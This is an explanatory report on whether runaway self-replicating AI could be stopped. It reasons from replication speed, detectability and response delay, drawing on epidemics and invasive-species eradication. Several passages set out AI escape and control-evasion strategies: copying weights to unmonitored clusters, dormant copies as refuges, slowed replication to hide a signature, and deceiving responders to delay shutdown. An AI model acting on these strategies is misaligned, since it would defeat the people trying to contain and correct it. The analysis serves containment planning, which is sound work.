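# Physical detectability and replication speed as determinants of whether runaway AI can be stopped

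## The quantities that decide whether a spreading system can be stopped

Runaway AI is an AI-driven system that keeps increasing its own numbers or resources against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Discussions of the danger usually focus on the system's goals and intelligence, but whether people could stop it also depends on how large and visible it is, how fast it multiplies, what it needs to multiply, and who owns the machines it runs on. People have long fought things that multiply, such as viruses, hornets, rats and computer worms, and a few measurable quantities did much to determine the outcomes.

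A single misbehaving machine can be stopped by switching it off. Large AI services are harder to stop because, although their owners can turn off individual servers, the strongest systems run across many computers at once. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it, "There's no single plug to pull." Those servers still have an owner who can find them and wants them off, but a population of AIs that copies itself may not. Shutting it down then requires reaching every copy, because one survivor can rebuild the rest, and doing so faster than new copies appear.

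How easily an AI can be shut down depends heavily on where it is running. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but it is unclear whether one that has spread widely over personal computers can be shut down at all. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that by the time operators notice an escape attempt, the AI could already have code running elsewhere, including on computers that nobody would agree to turn off.

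Runaway AI is a narrower idea than "loss of control", the usual term in policy writing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies that term to advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases in which people passively hand control over. A system can be out of control in that sense without growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that the systems of the time lacked the combination of skills needed for loss of control. In August, the Singapore Consensus cited experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown, but described them as evidence about component capabilities, not about full loss of control.

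### Three forms of runaway AI

The spreading system closest to existing technology is software that is copied between computers people have already built. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called its weights, and copying that file to another computer, along with the program that runs it, creates a second working model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), language models did this themselves on deliberately vulnerable test machines, and some of the copies made further copies. Such software needs no mine or factory, but it depends completely on other people's chips, electricity and network connections. It can also be hard to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a computing cluster nobody monitors. Even if only a limited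 group of people had received the weights, it would be extremely difficult to check that none of them had passed on a copy.

A second possibility is an AI that directs robots and factories to build more robots and factories. Such a system would be bulky and would have to move ore, metal and power in quantities that are hard to hide. But it could eventually produce for itself the resources that software has to take from others. For example, cutting it off from the grid would achieve little if it had built its own power stations.

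The remaining form is an AI that uses microscopic or biological replicators, either tiny machines or engineered organisms. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that, "at least if we make no preparation", dangerous replicators could easily be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". Freitas (2000) quotes this warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tries to quantify the threat, and concludes that vigilant monitoring would permit early detection. The replicators need not be intelligent. An AI might design and release them, and switching off the AI would not stop them.

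### The shared terms

All three forms contain a replicator, meaning anything that makes working copies of itself from inputs it finds or receives. The terms below apply equally to a virus, a rat or a computer program.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time | The time a population of replicators takes to double | Duckweed covers an eighth of a pond on Monday and a quarter on Thursday: three days |
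| Detection threshold | The population size at which somebody notices that the replicator exists | A family sees its first mouse when ten are already living in the house |
| Response delay | The time from detection to the moment countermeasures take effect | Ten minutes pass between the first sight of a fire and water on the flames |
| Removal rate | The share of the population that countermeasures eliminate per unit of time | A gardener pulls up a third of the weeds each week |
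| Signature | A physical trace, such as heat, network traffic or power use, by which people can notice a replicator | Droppings behind the cooker |
| Refuge | A place or group of hosts that countermeasures do not reach and from which the population can regrow | The wall cavity where nobody can set a trap |
| Closure | The share of its own parts, materials and energy that a replicating system can supply for itself | A farm that grows 60 per cent of its own food |
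| Choke point | An input or service that the whole population needs and that a few people can cut off | The stopcock that shuts off every tap in a house |

The more closure a system has, the fewer choke points remain, because outsiders cannot withhold an input that the system makes for itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need in order to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. Each is a candidate choke point, but people depend on most of them too, so shutting them down would also do harm. Software might also have a refuge, since an AI under containment could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures ended. For that reason, Gruetzemacher's framework treats containment and removal as separate steps, and lifting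 containment before removal is finished would allow the AI to spread again.

### Growth during the delay

Suppose that people notice a population at size N, that their countermeasures take effect after a delay D, and that the doubling time is T. The population doubles D/T times while they prepare, so by the time they act it has grown to

N × 2^(D/T).

A population that doubles in every period T has a growth rate of ln 2 / T, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Countermeasures subtract their removal rate from this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) similarly expresses the growth of a machine population as its birth rate minus its death rate. The population therefore shrinks only if the removal rate exceeds ln 2 / T. If the removal rate is exactly twice the growth rate, the population halves in each period T, so a week of unchecked growth takes a week to undo.

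Suppose people notice a replicator at 1,000 units and can act against it seven days later, and only the doubling time, T, varies. If T is a year, the population has reached about 1,013 by then, and removing a little over 0.2 per cent of it per day is enough to make it shrink, so even a slow response could work. If T is a day, there are 128,000 units, and countermeasures must work fast enough to halve the population daily just to keep it from growing. If T is an hour, the population would pass 16 billion units within the first day. The formula gives a 54-digit number for day seven, which only shows that the population will have reached some resource limit by then.

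COVID-19 in Europe in early 2020 fell in the middle of this range. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimates that confirmed cases doubled about every three days before governments intervened, varying from 2.2 to 4.3 days between countries. An intervention typically took at least nine days to show an effect in the figures, which is long enough for three doublings, and daily cases in Britain did rise about eightfold in the nine days after the first national measure. Part of that lag was a delay in observing the effect, but governments also needed to see whether one measure had worked before they could sensibly choose the next. The paper's main argument is that planners can judge when to act better from growth speed and delay than from the better-known reproduction number, which carries no information about time.

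Earlier detection helps less than one might expect. Noticing the replicator at 100 units instead of 1,000 gains only the time it takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.3 doubling times. That is more than three years for the replicator that doubles yearly, a little over three days for the daily one, and about three hours and twenty minutes for the hourly one. The same arithmetic applies to spending on capacity. In the preprint of their paper, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the immense effort of doubling a region's hospital beds gained three days. In this model, detecting the replicator at a tenth of the size is worth exactly as much as cutting the response delay by 3.3 doubling times. When the delay consists mostly of meetings and authorisations, cutting it may well cost less than improving surveillance.

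Those 3.3 doublings can decide whether the spread is stopped when removal has a ceiling in absolute numbers, as it usually does, because there are only so many contact tracers, trappers or engineers. Suppose they can remove at most 10,000 units a day from the population that doubles daily. They can shrink it only if it is below about 14,400 units (10,000 divided by 0.69). If they noticed it at 100 units, it would reach 12,800 after the seven-day delay, and they could slowly eliminate it. If they noticed it at 1,000, it would reach 128,000 and keep growing, even with the same staff and the same delay. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (2020) describes a tipping point of this kind in a model of contact tracing, where the spread accelerates by itself once new infections exceed the tracers' capacity. A removal rate measured in a small outbreak may therefore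 be a poor guide to a large one.

Delay also limits how finely a government can adjust its countermeasures. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled...?* (2020), by the control engineer Francesco Casella, examines whether a government could hold an epidemic at a chosen level by tightening and loosening its rules in response to daily test reports. Even under optimistic assumptions, this works only if the total delay is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. The real delays were nine to twelve days, while doubling times were roughly four to six days even after the first restrictions or changes in behaviour had slowed the spread. The limit doesn't apply to suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make the outbreak shrink, but suppression has to start early. Active cases in Italy peaked at about eight times the number on record when the government imposed its lockdown. Casella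 notes that the limit has not been proved for every conceivable policy. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, a government did steer by case counts, and shortening the delay in those counts from 14 days to two cut total cases by 80 per cent while requiring slightly milder restrictions on average.

By Casella's criterion, anyone trying to manage a replicator that doubles daily would need to observe, decide and act within about five and a half hours. That limit is hard to meet with a plan that proceeds in steps. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures against an AI that deliberately resists control, and reserves automatic circuit breakers for accidents. Escalation keeps the damage in proportion, and the case for caution is strong because the most severe measures include shutting down power grids. But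 if officials wait to see whether one step has worked before they authorise the next, each wait adds to the delay, D. Pellis and colleagues describe European governments doing this in 2020, introducing one measure after another while cases kept growing. Some AI companies have moved towards stopping an agent before they have established whether it is dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a dangerous-looking agent must pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A population that doubles every hour would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in that time.

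### Where the model breaks down

Nothing grows exponentially for long. Freitas and Merkle give four conditions for exponential growth: abundant inputs of material, energy and information; somewhere to put the waste; no geometric obstacles to placing or moving new units; and freedom from excessive mortality, predation and other outside restrictions. As a population uses up its surroundings, its growth slows and its size levels off, producing an S-shaped (logistic) curve. This limit is only partly reassuring to people trying to stop a replicator, because it may lie far above the size at which the damage becomes intolerable. A formula that ignores the limit overestimates the population only late in the process.

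Geometry can slow growth much sooner. If hexagonal factories on a plain each build copies on adjoining plots, doubling stops after five generations, because neighbours then surround the oldest units. Only the factories at the edge can still reproduce, so the total grows roughly with the square of time, which is far slower than doubling. Defenders can also concentrate on the visible front. This protection fails if the replicator can start copies far away. Numerous well-separated starting points postpone the slowdown, and Freitas calculated that airborne replicators drifting at ten metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site but only three days from a hundred. Software can spread this way by default, since a copy can start on another continent as easily as in the next room.

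The most serious gap concerns replicators that plan. The formula treats N, D and T as fixed numbers, which is a tolerable simplification for a virus or a rat. But an AI might choose to copy itself slowly to leave a fainter signature, and speed up only once it had spread widely. Detection at a small size would then be unlikely, and the early growth rate would be a poor basis for predicting the later one. The AI might also lengthen the response delay by deceiving the people who decide how to respond. These strategies have physical limits. For instance, faster microscopic replicators give off more heat, and a factory cannot be both large and inconspicuous for long. Still, the model works best for replicators that do not react to their opponents, and it is probably too optimistic about stopping those that do.

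We can judge the cases that follow by their doubling time, size at detection, response delay and removal rate, and by the inputs and infrastructure each replicator depends on. Records of these exist for past outbreaks, biological invasions and computer worms. Robot factories and microscopic machines have no such history, so we have to rely on engineering estimates for them.

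## SARS and COVID-19: spread before symptoms

The viruses that cause SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and COVID-19 are closely related, and both began to spread among people in China, 17 years apart. Health authorities stopped SARS within eight months, but COVID-19 is still circulating.

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists 8,096 cases and 774 deaths in its *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015). According to the US public health agency CDC, the WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that all known person-to-person transmission had stopped. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. By 11 March 2020, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the virus had reached more than 100 countries. Countries went on to record hundreds of millions of cases and millions of deaths.

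Early detection doesn't explain why SARS was contained and COVID-19 wasn't. According to *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), a WHO report written during the outbreak, SARS had been spreading for nearly three months when the Chinese health ministry reported it on 11 February 2003, with 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 12 other guests and visitors, who carried the virus to Toronto and into hospitals in Hong Kong, Viet Nam and Singapore. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. There was no vaccine or treatment, and every available test had serious limitations, so countries relied on isolating patients and tracing their contacts. After the alert, every country with imported cases either prevented further transmission or kept it very low, except in some provinces of China. For example,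 when a doctor from Singapore developed symptoms on a trip to the United States, the WHO identified the doctor's flight home, the authorities isolated the doctor during a stopover in Frankfurt, and the virus didn't spread further in Germany.

SARS was not clearly less infectious than COVID-19. Epidemiologists measure infectiousness with the reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections one infected host causes when no countermeasures are taken. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. The outbreak shrinks only once countermeasures push the actual number of new infections per case below 1. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives an R0 of 2 to 4 for SARS in Hong Kong. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses 2.19 and a more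 optimistic 1.57 for early COVID-19 in Wuhan.

SARS patients shed the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. But COVID-19 patients were most infectious at or before their first symptoms, according to *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020).

### The share of spread that isolation misses

A year after SARS, Fraser and colleagues built a model to work out when two simple measures can stop an outbreak: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining the people they may have infected. The model uses two curves to describe an infected person over time. One gives the person's infectiousness on each day since infection, and the area under it is R0. The other gives the probability that the person still has no symptoms. Both curves are used to calculate theta (θ), the share of transmission that happens before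 symptoms appear or from people who never develop any.

The simplest condition for control follows directly. An infected person causes R0 × θ infections without symptoms and R0 × (1 − θ) with them. If everybody goes into perfect isolation the moment symptoms start, the second group of infections disappears and only R0 × θ remain. The outbreak therefore shrinks only if

R0 × θ < 1.

If isolation prevents only a fraction e of the infections that would follow symptoms, each infected person still causes R0 × (1 − e + eθ) infections. The table shows the results for two diseases, each with an R0 of 3.

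| Effectiveness of isolation (e) | Infections per person if θ = 0.1 | Infections per person if θ = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 1.76 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.35 |

With θ at 0.1, perfect isolation reduces 100 cases to 30 in the next round of infection, then to 9, then to about 3. Health services can miss almost a quarter of the transmission from sick people and still stop the outbreak. With θ at 0.45, 100 cases grow to 135 and then 182 even with perfect isolation. Isolation slows the outbreak considerably, but cases still double every 2.3 rounds.

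In practice, people fall ill days before they are admitted to hospital. Fraser and colleagues account for this by redefining θ as the share of transmission that happens before isolation, so any delay in isolating patients raises θ. In Hong Kong, patients waited less time for admission late in the SARS outbreak than at the start, but they still waited two days or more.

They then estimated both quantities for four viruses. The last column below is the highest R0 that perfect isolation could contain, which is 1/θ.

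| Virus | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong; about 1–7 across several epidemics | Below 11% | At least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | At least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Above 1, at most about 5 | Above 80% | At most 1.25 |

SARS is the only one of the four diseases that isolation alone could reliably stop. Smallpox needs contact tracing as well if its R0 is near the top of the range. Influenza would probably keep spreading even if health services isolated and traced 90 per cent of cases, because so much of its transmission happens before symptoms appear.

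These estimates vary in quality. The SARS figure is pessimistic because the researchers deliberately chose assumptions that would make θ as large as possible. The influenza figures draw on an outbreak at a boys' boarding school and an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. Fraser's smallpox estimate conflicts with the one in *When Is Quarantine a Useful Control Strategy for Emerging Infectious Diseases?* (Day, Park and colleagues, 2006), which puts the share near 100 per cent. Fraser's seems better grounded, because it comes from a detailed analysis of an outbreak in Nigeria, whereas Day and colleagues inferred theirs from typical incubation and infectious periods.

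Of the four, HIV best shows that slow growth doesn't make a replicator manageable if nobody knows who is infected. HIV takes years to spread as far as influenza does in weeks, which should have given the authorities plenty of time to respond. But infected people usually feel well for years and can infect others throughout. By the time they develop AIDS, most of the transmission they will cause has already happened, so isolating them or persuading them to change their behaviour then prevents very little.

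Finding infections without waiting for symptoms did help against HIV. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a review published by the Royal Society, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the change in the pandemic's course to programmes that test people and start treatment as soon as a test is positive. Treatment suppresses the virus, which reduces transmission. In this report's terms, a positive test serves as the signature of an infection that has not yet caused symptoms.

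### COVID-19 and the limits of contact tracing

*Temporal dynamics* modelled 77 pairs of people in which one had infected the other, and estimated that 44 per cent of COVID-19 transmission happens before symptoms (confidence interval 25 to 69 per cent). With Wuhan's R0 of 2.19, each infected person would infect an average of 0.96 others before showing symptoms. Perfect isolation as soon as symptoms appeared might therefore just have contained the virus, but isolation that was 90 per cent effective would have left 1.09 infections per person, and the outbreak would have grown.

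Even that is slightly too favourable, because the 44 per cent excludes people who never develop symptoms. Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, reviewed the evidence and found that such people infected their contacts only about a third as often as people with symptoms. In the 13 modelling studies they examined, people who never developed symptoms contributed less to total transmission than people who had yet to fall ill. The studies differed too much to combine into a single figure.

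The measured share of transmission that occurs before symptoms also depends on how quickly health services isolate patients. Sun and colleagues reconstructed chains of infection among 1,178 infected people in the Chinese province of Hunan and estimated that 63 per cent of transmission came before symptoms. The share was 87 per cent among patients isolated within two days of falling ill and 48 per cent among those isolated after more than six days. This difference came from the timing of isolation, not from the virus, because fast isolation prevented most of the later infections and so raised the proportion that came before symptoms. A rising presymptomatic share during an outbreak can therefore be a sign that isolation is working. In the condition R0 × θ < 1, θ should be the share in an outbreak without any control measures.

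Hidden infections also make it hard to predict whether a young outbreak will become a major epidemic. In a simple model, the chance that I infected people start one is about 1 − (1/R0)^I. If R0 is 2, one infected person has a 50 per cent chance of starting a major epidemic, and two more unseen cases raise that to 88 per cent. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, simulated Ebola outbreaks with perfect records of symptomatic cases. When the forecast chance of a major outbreak was between 50 and 60 per cent, the true chance could be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent.

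Contact tracing can reach some of these hidden infections. *To trace or not to trace* (2026) explains that tracing identifies people by whom they have met rather than by their symptoms, so tracers can quarantine an infected contact who still feels well. For the disease with an R0 of 3 and a θ of 0.45, perfect isolation leaves 1.35 infections per person, and tracing would need to prevent only about a quarter of those to bring the number down to one. In Fraser's simulations, perfect tracing cut transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was at least 90 per cent effective.

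Contact tracing usually starts with a sick person, who may already have infected others. Tracers have to reach the person's contacts before those contacts infect anyone else, and they will rarely manage this with influenza, which has an incubation period of about two days. Isolation and tracing also fail for the same people, because a patient who escapes isolation never names any contacts. Fraser and colleagues found that treating the two failures as independent overestimated the benefit of tracing, sometimes substantially.

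In a newer model, from *Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control* (2025), contact tracing alone can control an epidemic with an R0 of up to about 3.1. Strong social distancing raises that limit to about 12.9, because people then have fewer contacts to infect and tracers have fewer to find. Hunan combined the two measures, with health workers following 15,648 close contacts during the province's lockdown, and had suppressed its outbreak by March 2020. COVID-19 was therefore containable in some places for some time, although containing it was far more burdensome than containing SARS.

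Mass quarantine is often unnecessary if isolation already works. Day and colleagues calculated that when isolation alone holds transmission to 0.5 infections per person, perfect quarantine prevents only one infection for each initial case. By the same formula, it prevents nine when transmission is 0.9. For SARS, they estimated that isolation alone held transmission to between 0.28 and 0.46 infections per person. This suggests money would have been better spent on faster and more secure isolation than on confining large numbers of people, very few of whom had the disease.

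An outbreak in 2026 shows that R0 alone is a poor guide to how hard a virus is to contain. Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, caused a cluster of severe illness on a cruise ship. In *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) modelled its spread with an R0 of 2.12, about the same as for early COVID-19. But about 23 days pass between symptoms appearing in a patient and in the people they infect, and most infections cause obvious, severe disease. Roughly three quarters of the simulated outbreaks had fewer than 50 cases in four months without any intervention. That share rose to at least 95 per cent if health services isolated more than half of all patients from the start. These numbers depend on data from a single earlier outbreak in Argentina, and the model assumes that transmission without symptoms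 is negligible. If that assumption is wrong, isolation would work less well.

### How much error a response can absorb

Fraser's condition describes an ideal response with no delay. Officials also need to know how far a real response could fall short before the outbreak grew out of control. Parag (2024), in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?*, borrows two measures from control engineering for this purpose. He treats an epidemic as a feedback loop in which infections cause more infections and countermeasures weaken the loop.

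The gain margin is the factor by which transmission could increase before a controlled outbreak started to grow again. A gain margin of 2 means the response could withstand a doubling of transmission, perhaps from a new variant or growing carelessness. If an outbreak is already out of control, the margin is below 1, and a value of 0.5 means countermeasures must halve infections. The delay margin is the extra lag the response can tolerate. If it is seven days, a response that runs more than a week late will fail.

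Under ideal conditions the gain margin is 1/R, where R is the reproduction number with countermeasures in place, and a controlled outbreak can tolerate any delay. This is the usual reading of R, but it holds only if countermeasures take effect at once and reduce infections without changing their timing. Parag gives an example in which countermeasures lower the reproduction number from 4 to 0.5. In one version the gain margin is 2 and delay is harmless. In another, the countermeasures also shorten the time between one infection and the next to about two days. The gain margin is still 2, but the delay margin falls to 4.2 days for one of the infection patterns he tested. When he added a lag of 3.5 days, infections swung up and down and the outbreak came close to escaping control. R was 0.5 in both versions and the long-run growth rates were similar, so officials could not have detected the difference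 from either number.

Incomplete surveillance has a similar effect. If R0 is 5, measures that act only on known cases cannot control the outbreak unless they reach more than 80 per cent of infections. Late reporting can also make a response fail, even when every case is eventually reported. In a simulation with an R0 of 2 and a response designed to have a gain margin of 2, control failed once the average reporting lag reached about four days. As in Casella's analysis of daily test reports, the response was matched to an outbreak that had since changed.

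The framework also covers measures aimed at only part of a population. Suppose that 20 per cent of infected people are superspreaders and the authorities stop them all from infecting anyone. If the others infect 1.1 people each on average, the outbreak shrinks, because 0.8 × 1.1 is 0.88, which is below 1. If they infect 1.5 each, it grows, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. A response can therefore fail because of a refuge, a part of the population it doesn't reach, even if it works perfectly everywhere else.

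The exact figures in days are less reliable than the general point. They depend on the mathematical form Parag chose for the countermeasures, and he acknowledges that little is known about how real countermeasures change the timing of infections. The model also leaves out the cost of the measures and the role of chance, which matters when cases are few.

### What the models leave out

Thompson and colleagues reviewed what else determines whether an outbreak can be controlled, beginning with what "control" means. It can mean ending transmission in an area, keeping R below 1, or keeping severe cases below a level that hospitals can manage. The SARS response met the strictest of these standards by ending transmission worldwide. Australia and New Zealand pursued local elimination of COVID-19, while many other countries imposed lockdowns mainly to protect their hospitals. Where vaccination has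 made severe illness rare, COVID-19 could now be described as under control, even though the virus is everywhere.

People's willingness to cooperate matters as much as the biology. Sick people may go to work if staying home would lose them income, and people may avoid a test if the disease carries a stigma, as happened with mpox. Fear can help, because a disease that looks dangerous gives people a reason to follow the rules. SARS killed nearly one in ten recorded patients, so it gave people more reason to cooperate than a milder disease would. Distinctive symptoms also help by making cases easier to find. The review also notes that South Korea limited early COVID-19 transmission partly because its population accepted mass testing and contact tracing, while Italy and Britain needed harsher restrictions.

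Resources also limit tracing, which reaches the ceiling on removal described earlier once cases outnumber the tracers. Mask rules and limits on gatherings avoid this problem but burden everybody. Poorer countries had less access to tests and vaccines during the pandemic, and uncontrolled spread in one region can restart an outbreak in another that had ended it. National and local governments may also fail to coordinate, or may struggle to justify a strong response politically when a disease seems mild.

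The virus can also change. The Alpha variant of COVID-19 spread more easily than earlier variants, which led Britain to impose strict restrictions, and Omicron largely evaded antibodies from vaccines or earlier infections. A response that barely contains the virus can therefore fail even if nobody makes a mistake.

### From viruses to other replicators

The condition R0 × θ < 1 applies to any replicator, biological or not. If an average copy makes fewer than one further copy before somebody finds and stops it, the population shrinks. This condition is hard to meet when a replicator spreads quietly, and the experience with HIV suggests that slow growth doesn't make it much easier.

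However, much of what made SARS stoppable is specific to human disease. An infection ends when the patient recovers or dies, so health workers only had to keep patients away from other people for long enough and did not have to destroy the virus. A program copied onto a computer can stay there until somebody deletes it, so isolating it stops the copying but does not remove it. Its R0 also has no natural ceiling, because it can keep making copies for as long as it runs.

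A virus also cannot copy itself outside a host, and its hosts usually help the people fighting it. They notice that they are ill, seek treatment and try to remember whom they met. When that is not enough, keeping people apart slows every chain of infection at once. The owner of an infected computer may notice no symptoms, although network logs might record the computer's contacts better than a patient remembers theirs. A factory that built copies of itself from ore and sunlight would not need a host.

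Viruses adapt through mutation and selection but do not plan, so epidemiologists can estimate R0 and θ from the first few hundred cases and expect both estimates to remain useful for a while. An AI that hid until it had spread widely would be deliberately raising its own θ. Defenders could not wait for the equivalent of symptoms. They would have to test hosts that appear healthy, which is what finally worked against HIV.

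## Hornets, screwworms and island rats: removing the last individuals

A SARS infection ended by itself, but invasive animals and plants keep reproducing until somebody removes them, and a few survivors can undo years of work.

Pest managers distinguish control from eradication. Control means repeatedly killing part of a population to limit the damage, with no end date. Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, define eradication as permanently removing every wild population from a given area by a set deadline. Even a very large reduction can leave a campaign far from that goal. Feral pigs in Australia increase by an estimated 86 per cent a year after a cull. At that rate, a population cut by 99 per cent would recover in about seven and a half years.

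### What eradication requires

Bomford and O'Brien drew up conditions that pest managers still use, based on experience with goats on New Zealand islands, coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and human diseases. Three are essential:

- The removal rate exceeds the rate of increase at every population density.
- No new animals arrive.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk.

They list a fourth condition as desirable, which is that people can detect the animals at low densities. Without that, nobody can tell whether a campaign is working or has finished. They also ask whether eradication is worth more than continued control, and whether it would be legal and acceptable to the public. When the US Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to use non-lethal methods, which didn't work.

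The first condition is hard to meet because searching gets less productive as animals become scarce. If a hunter searches a hundredth of an island each day and kills every goat there, he will kill about ten a day when the island has 1,000 goats, but will take about 100 days to kill the last one. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers only 2,943 hectares, hunters needed 1,000 days of work to find and remove the last goat, and the last five cost $10,000 each.

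The Raoul campaign also took 12 years, which made the job harder. Goats that survived each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation grew back, giving them more cover and food, and their birth rate doubled. The hunters then had to remove twice the share of the herd each year to keep it shrinking. Bomford and O'Brien conclude that a campaign should be as fast as possible. Changing methods also helps. On Kapiti Island, trappers who could no longer catch the remaining possums brought in trained dogs. Goat hunters elsewhere have released a radio-collared "Judas goat" that joins the survivors and leads the hunters to them. An AI that survived a first attempt to remove it could presumably learn from the attempt faster than the goats did.

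A refuge can be a behavior as well as a place. If one rat in 100 refuses poisoned bait, doubling the amount of bait won't kill any more of those rats. If the refusal is hereditary, their offspring will refuse it too, and the next campaign will be less effective than the first.

Reinvasion can undo an otherwise successful eradication campaign. California has "eradicated" the oriental fruit fly 15 times by one count. In 2023 and 2024 the state declared seven fruit fly quarantines, the most ever in one year, and *New report*, from the University of California's agriculture division, puts the cost at more than $208 million. People also bring pests back on purpose. Australian officials believe that recreational hunters have released goats so they can hunt them.

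How far a pest travels can matter more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but spread slowly. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed much more slowly but spread much further. The ecologist Michael Usher, whose comparison Bomford and O'Brien cite, attributes the difference to dispersal. The growth formula given earlier ignores dispersal, so by that formula mink would have been the easiest of the three to eradicate.

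### The northern giant hornet

The northern giant hornet, a predator of honeybees that grows to about five centimetres, met nearly all the conditions. It came to public attention in late 2019 in Washington State, near the Canadian border. According to the Washington Invasive Species Council's *Northern giant hornet*, a homeowner found a large dead insect on the doormat, saw similar ones flying away, and posted about it on Reddit, where other users suggested reporting it. Members of the public later supplied about half of the state's confirmed detections. Few invasive insects get that much help, and the hornet's size and its nickname, "murder hornet", probably contributed.

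The hornet's yearly cycle gave the state time. A queen that has spent the winter alone starts a nest in spring and raises workers over the summer. In autumn the nest produces new queens, which mate and disperse, and the rest of the colony dies. Destroying the nest before the new queens leave removes the colony's whole next generation.

In October 2020, entomologists tied tiny radio transmitters to captured hornets and followed one to a nest in a tree near Blaine. The nest held about 200 queens. If just 2% of them had founded nests, that one nest would have led to four the following year. Ten months had passed since the first report, which would be a slow response to an epidemic, but the hornets had bred only once in that time. The team destroyed three more nests in August and September 2021 and found none afterwards.

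The state and federal agriculture departments declared the hornet eradicated on 18 December 2024, after three years without a confirmed detection. They waited that long because each year without a detection makes it less likely that hornets remain. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that hornets remain, and that a year of trapping and public reports would have an 80 per cent chance of revealing them. One year without a detection lowers the chance that hornets remain to 17 per cent, a second to 4 per cent, and a third to less than 1 per cent.

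That calculation treats each year as an independent test. A nest deep in a forest, far from traps and houses, might escape notice in the third year for the same reason as in the first. This is a modest worry with hornets, since a surviving nest would probably have produced others in places where they were easier to find. It would be a serious worry with a replicator that deliberately avoided the places people were watching.

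It is also hard to say how much the campaign contributed, because small founding populations often die out without any help. The result may not be permanent. Genetic tests linked the first Washington hornet to South Korea and a nest found on Vancouver Island the same year to Japan, which suggests that hornets had crossed the Pacific twice in a short time.

### Rats on islands

Rats breed several times a year and live in burrows, and on uninhabited islands nobody is there to report them. Managers there rarely try to hunt them one by one. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand environmental institute, a single aerial baiting can remove rodents, whereas goats and deer need a series of hunts with changing methods. Helicopters drop poisoned bait across the whole island, leaving no gap as large as one rat's home range. If all goes well, every rat dies within a few weeks, before any can breed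 or learn to avoid the bait.

*Invasive Rodent Eradication on Islands* (Howald et al., 2007) reports 332 successful rodent eradications and 35 failures worldwide, a success rate of about 90 per cent where the outcome was known. Failures are more common on warm islands, where land crabs eat the bait and coconut palms offer rats other food. Rats may also breed all year there, so nests can hold pups too young to eat bait when it falls.

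The largest success was on South Georgia in the South Atlantic, where a British charity spread bait over roughly 1,000 square kilometres between 2011 and 2015, at a cost of about £10 million. Glaciers made this possible by dividing the island into sections and making it hard for rats to cross between them. *Defining eradication units to control invasive pests* (2004) explains that a campaign needs a target population of manageable size, in an area that few outsiders can recolonise. The glaciers created several such areas, so the charity could clear one, wait, and return for the next. In 2018, after dogs and thousands of detection devices had found nothing, it declared the island free of rodents.

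On Henderson Island, a 43-square-kilometre British territory in the South Pacific, the same method failed. Helicopters dropped bait in August 2011 and killed almost all of an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 rats. In March 2012 somebody saw a single rat, and the population then recovered. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos et al., 2016) found that the survivors were not resistant to the poison, and their DNA ruled out a new arrival by boat. The paper estimated from the loss of genetic diversity that 60 to 80 rats had survived. The operation had killed about 99.9 per cent of the population, and ten doublings were enough to restore it.

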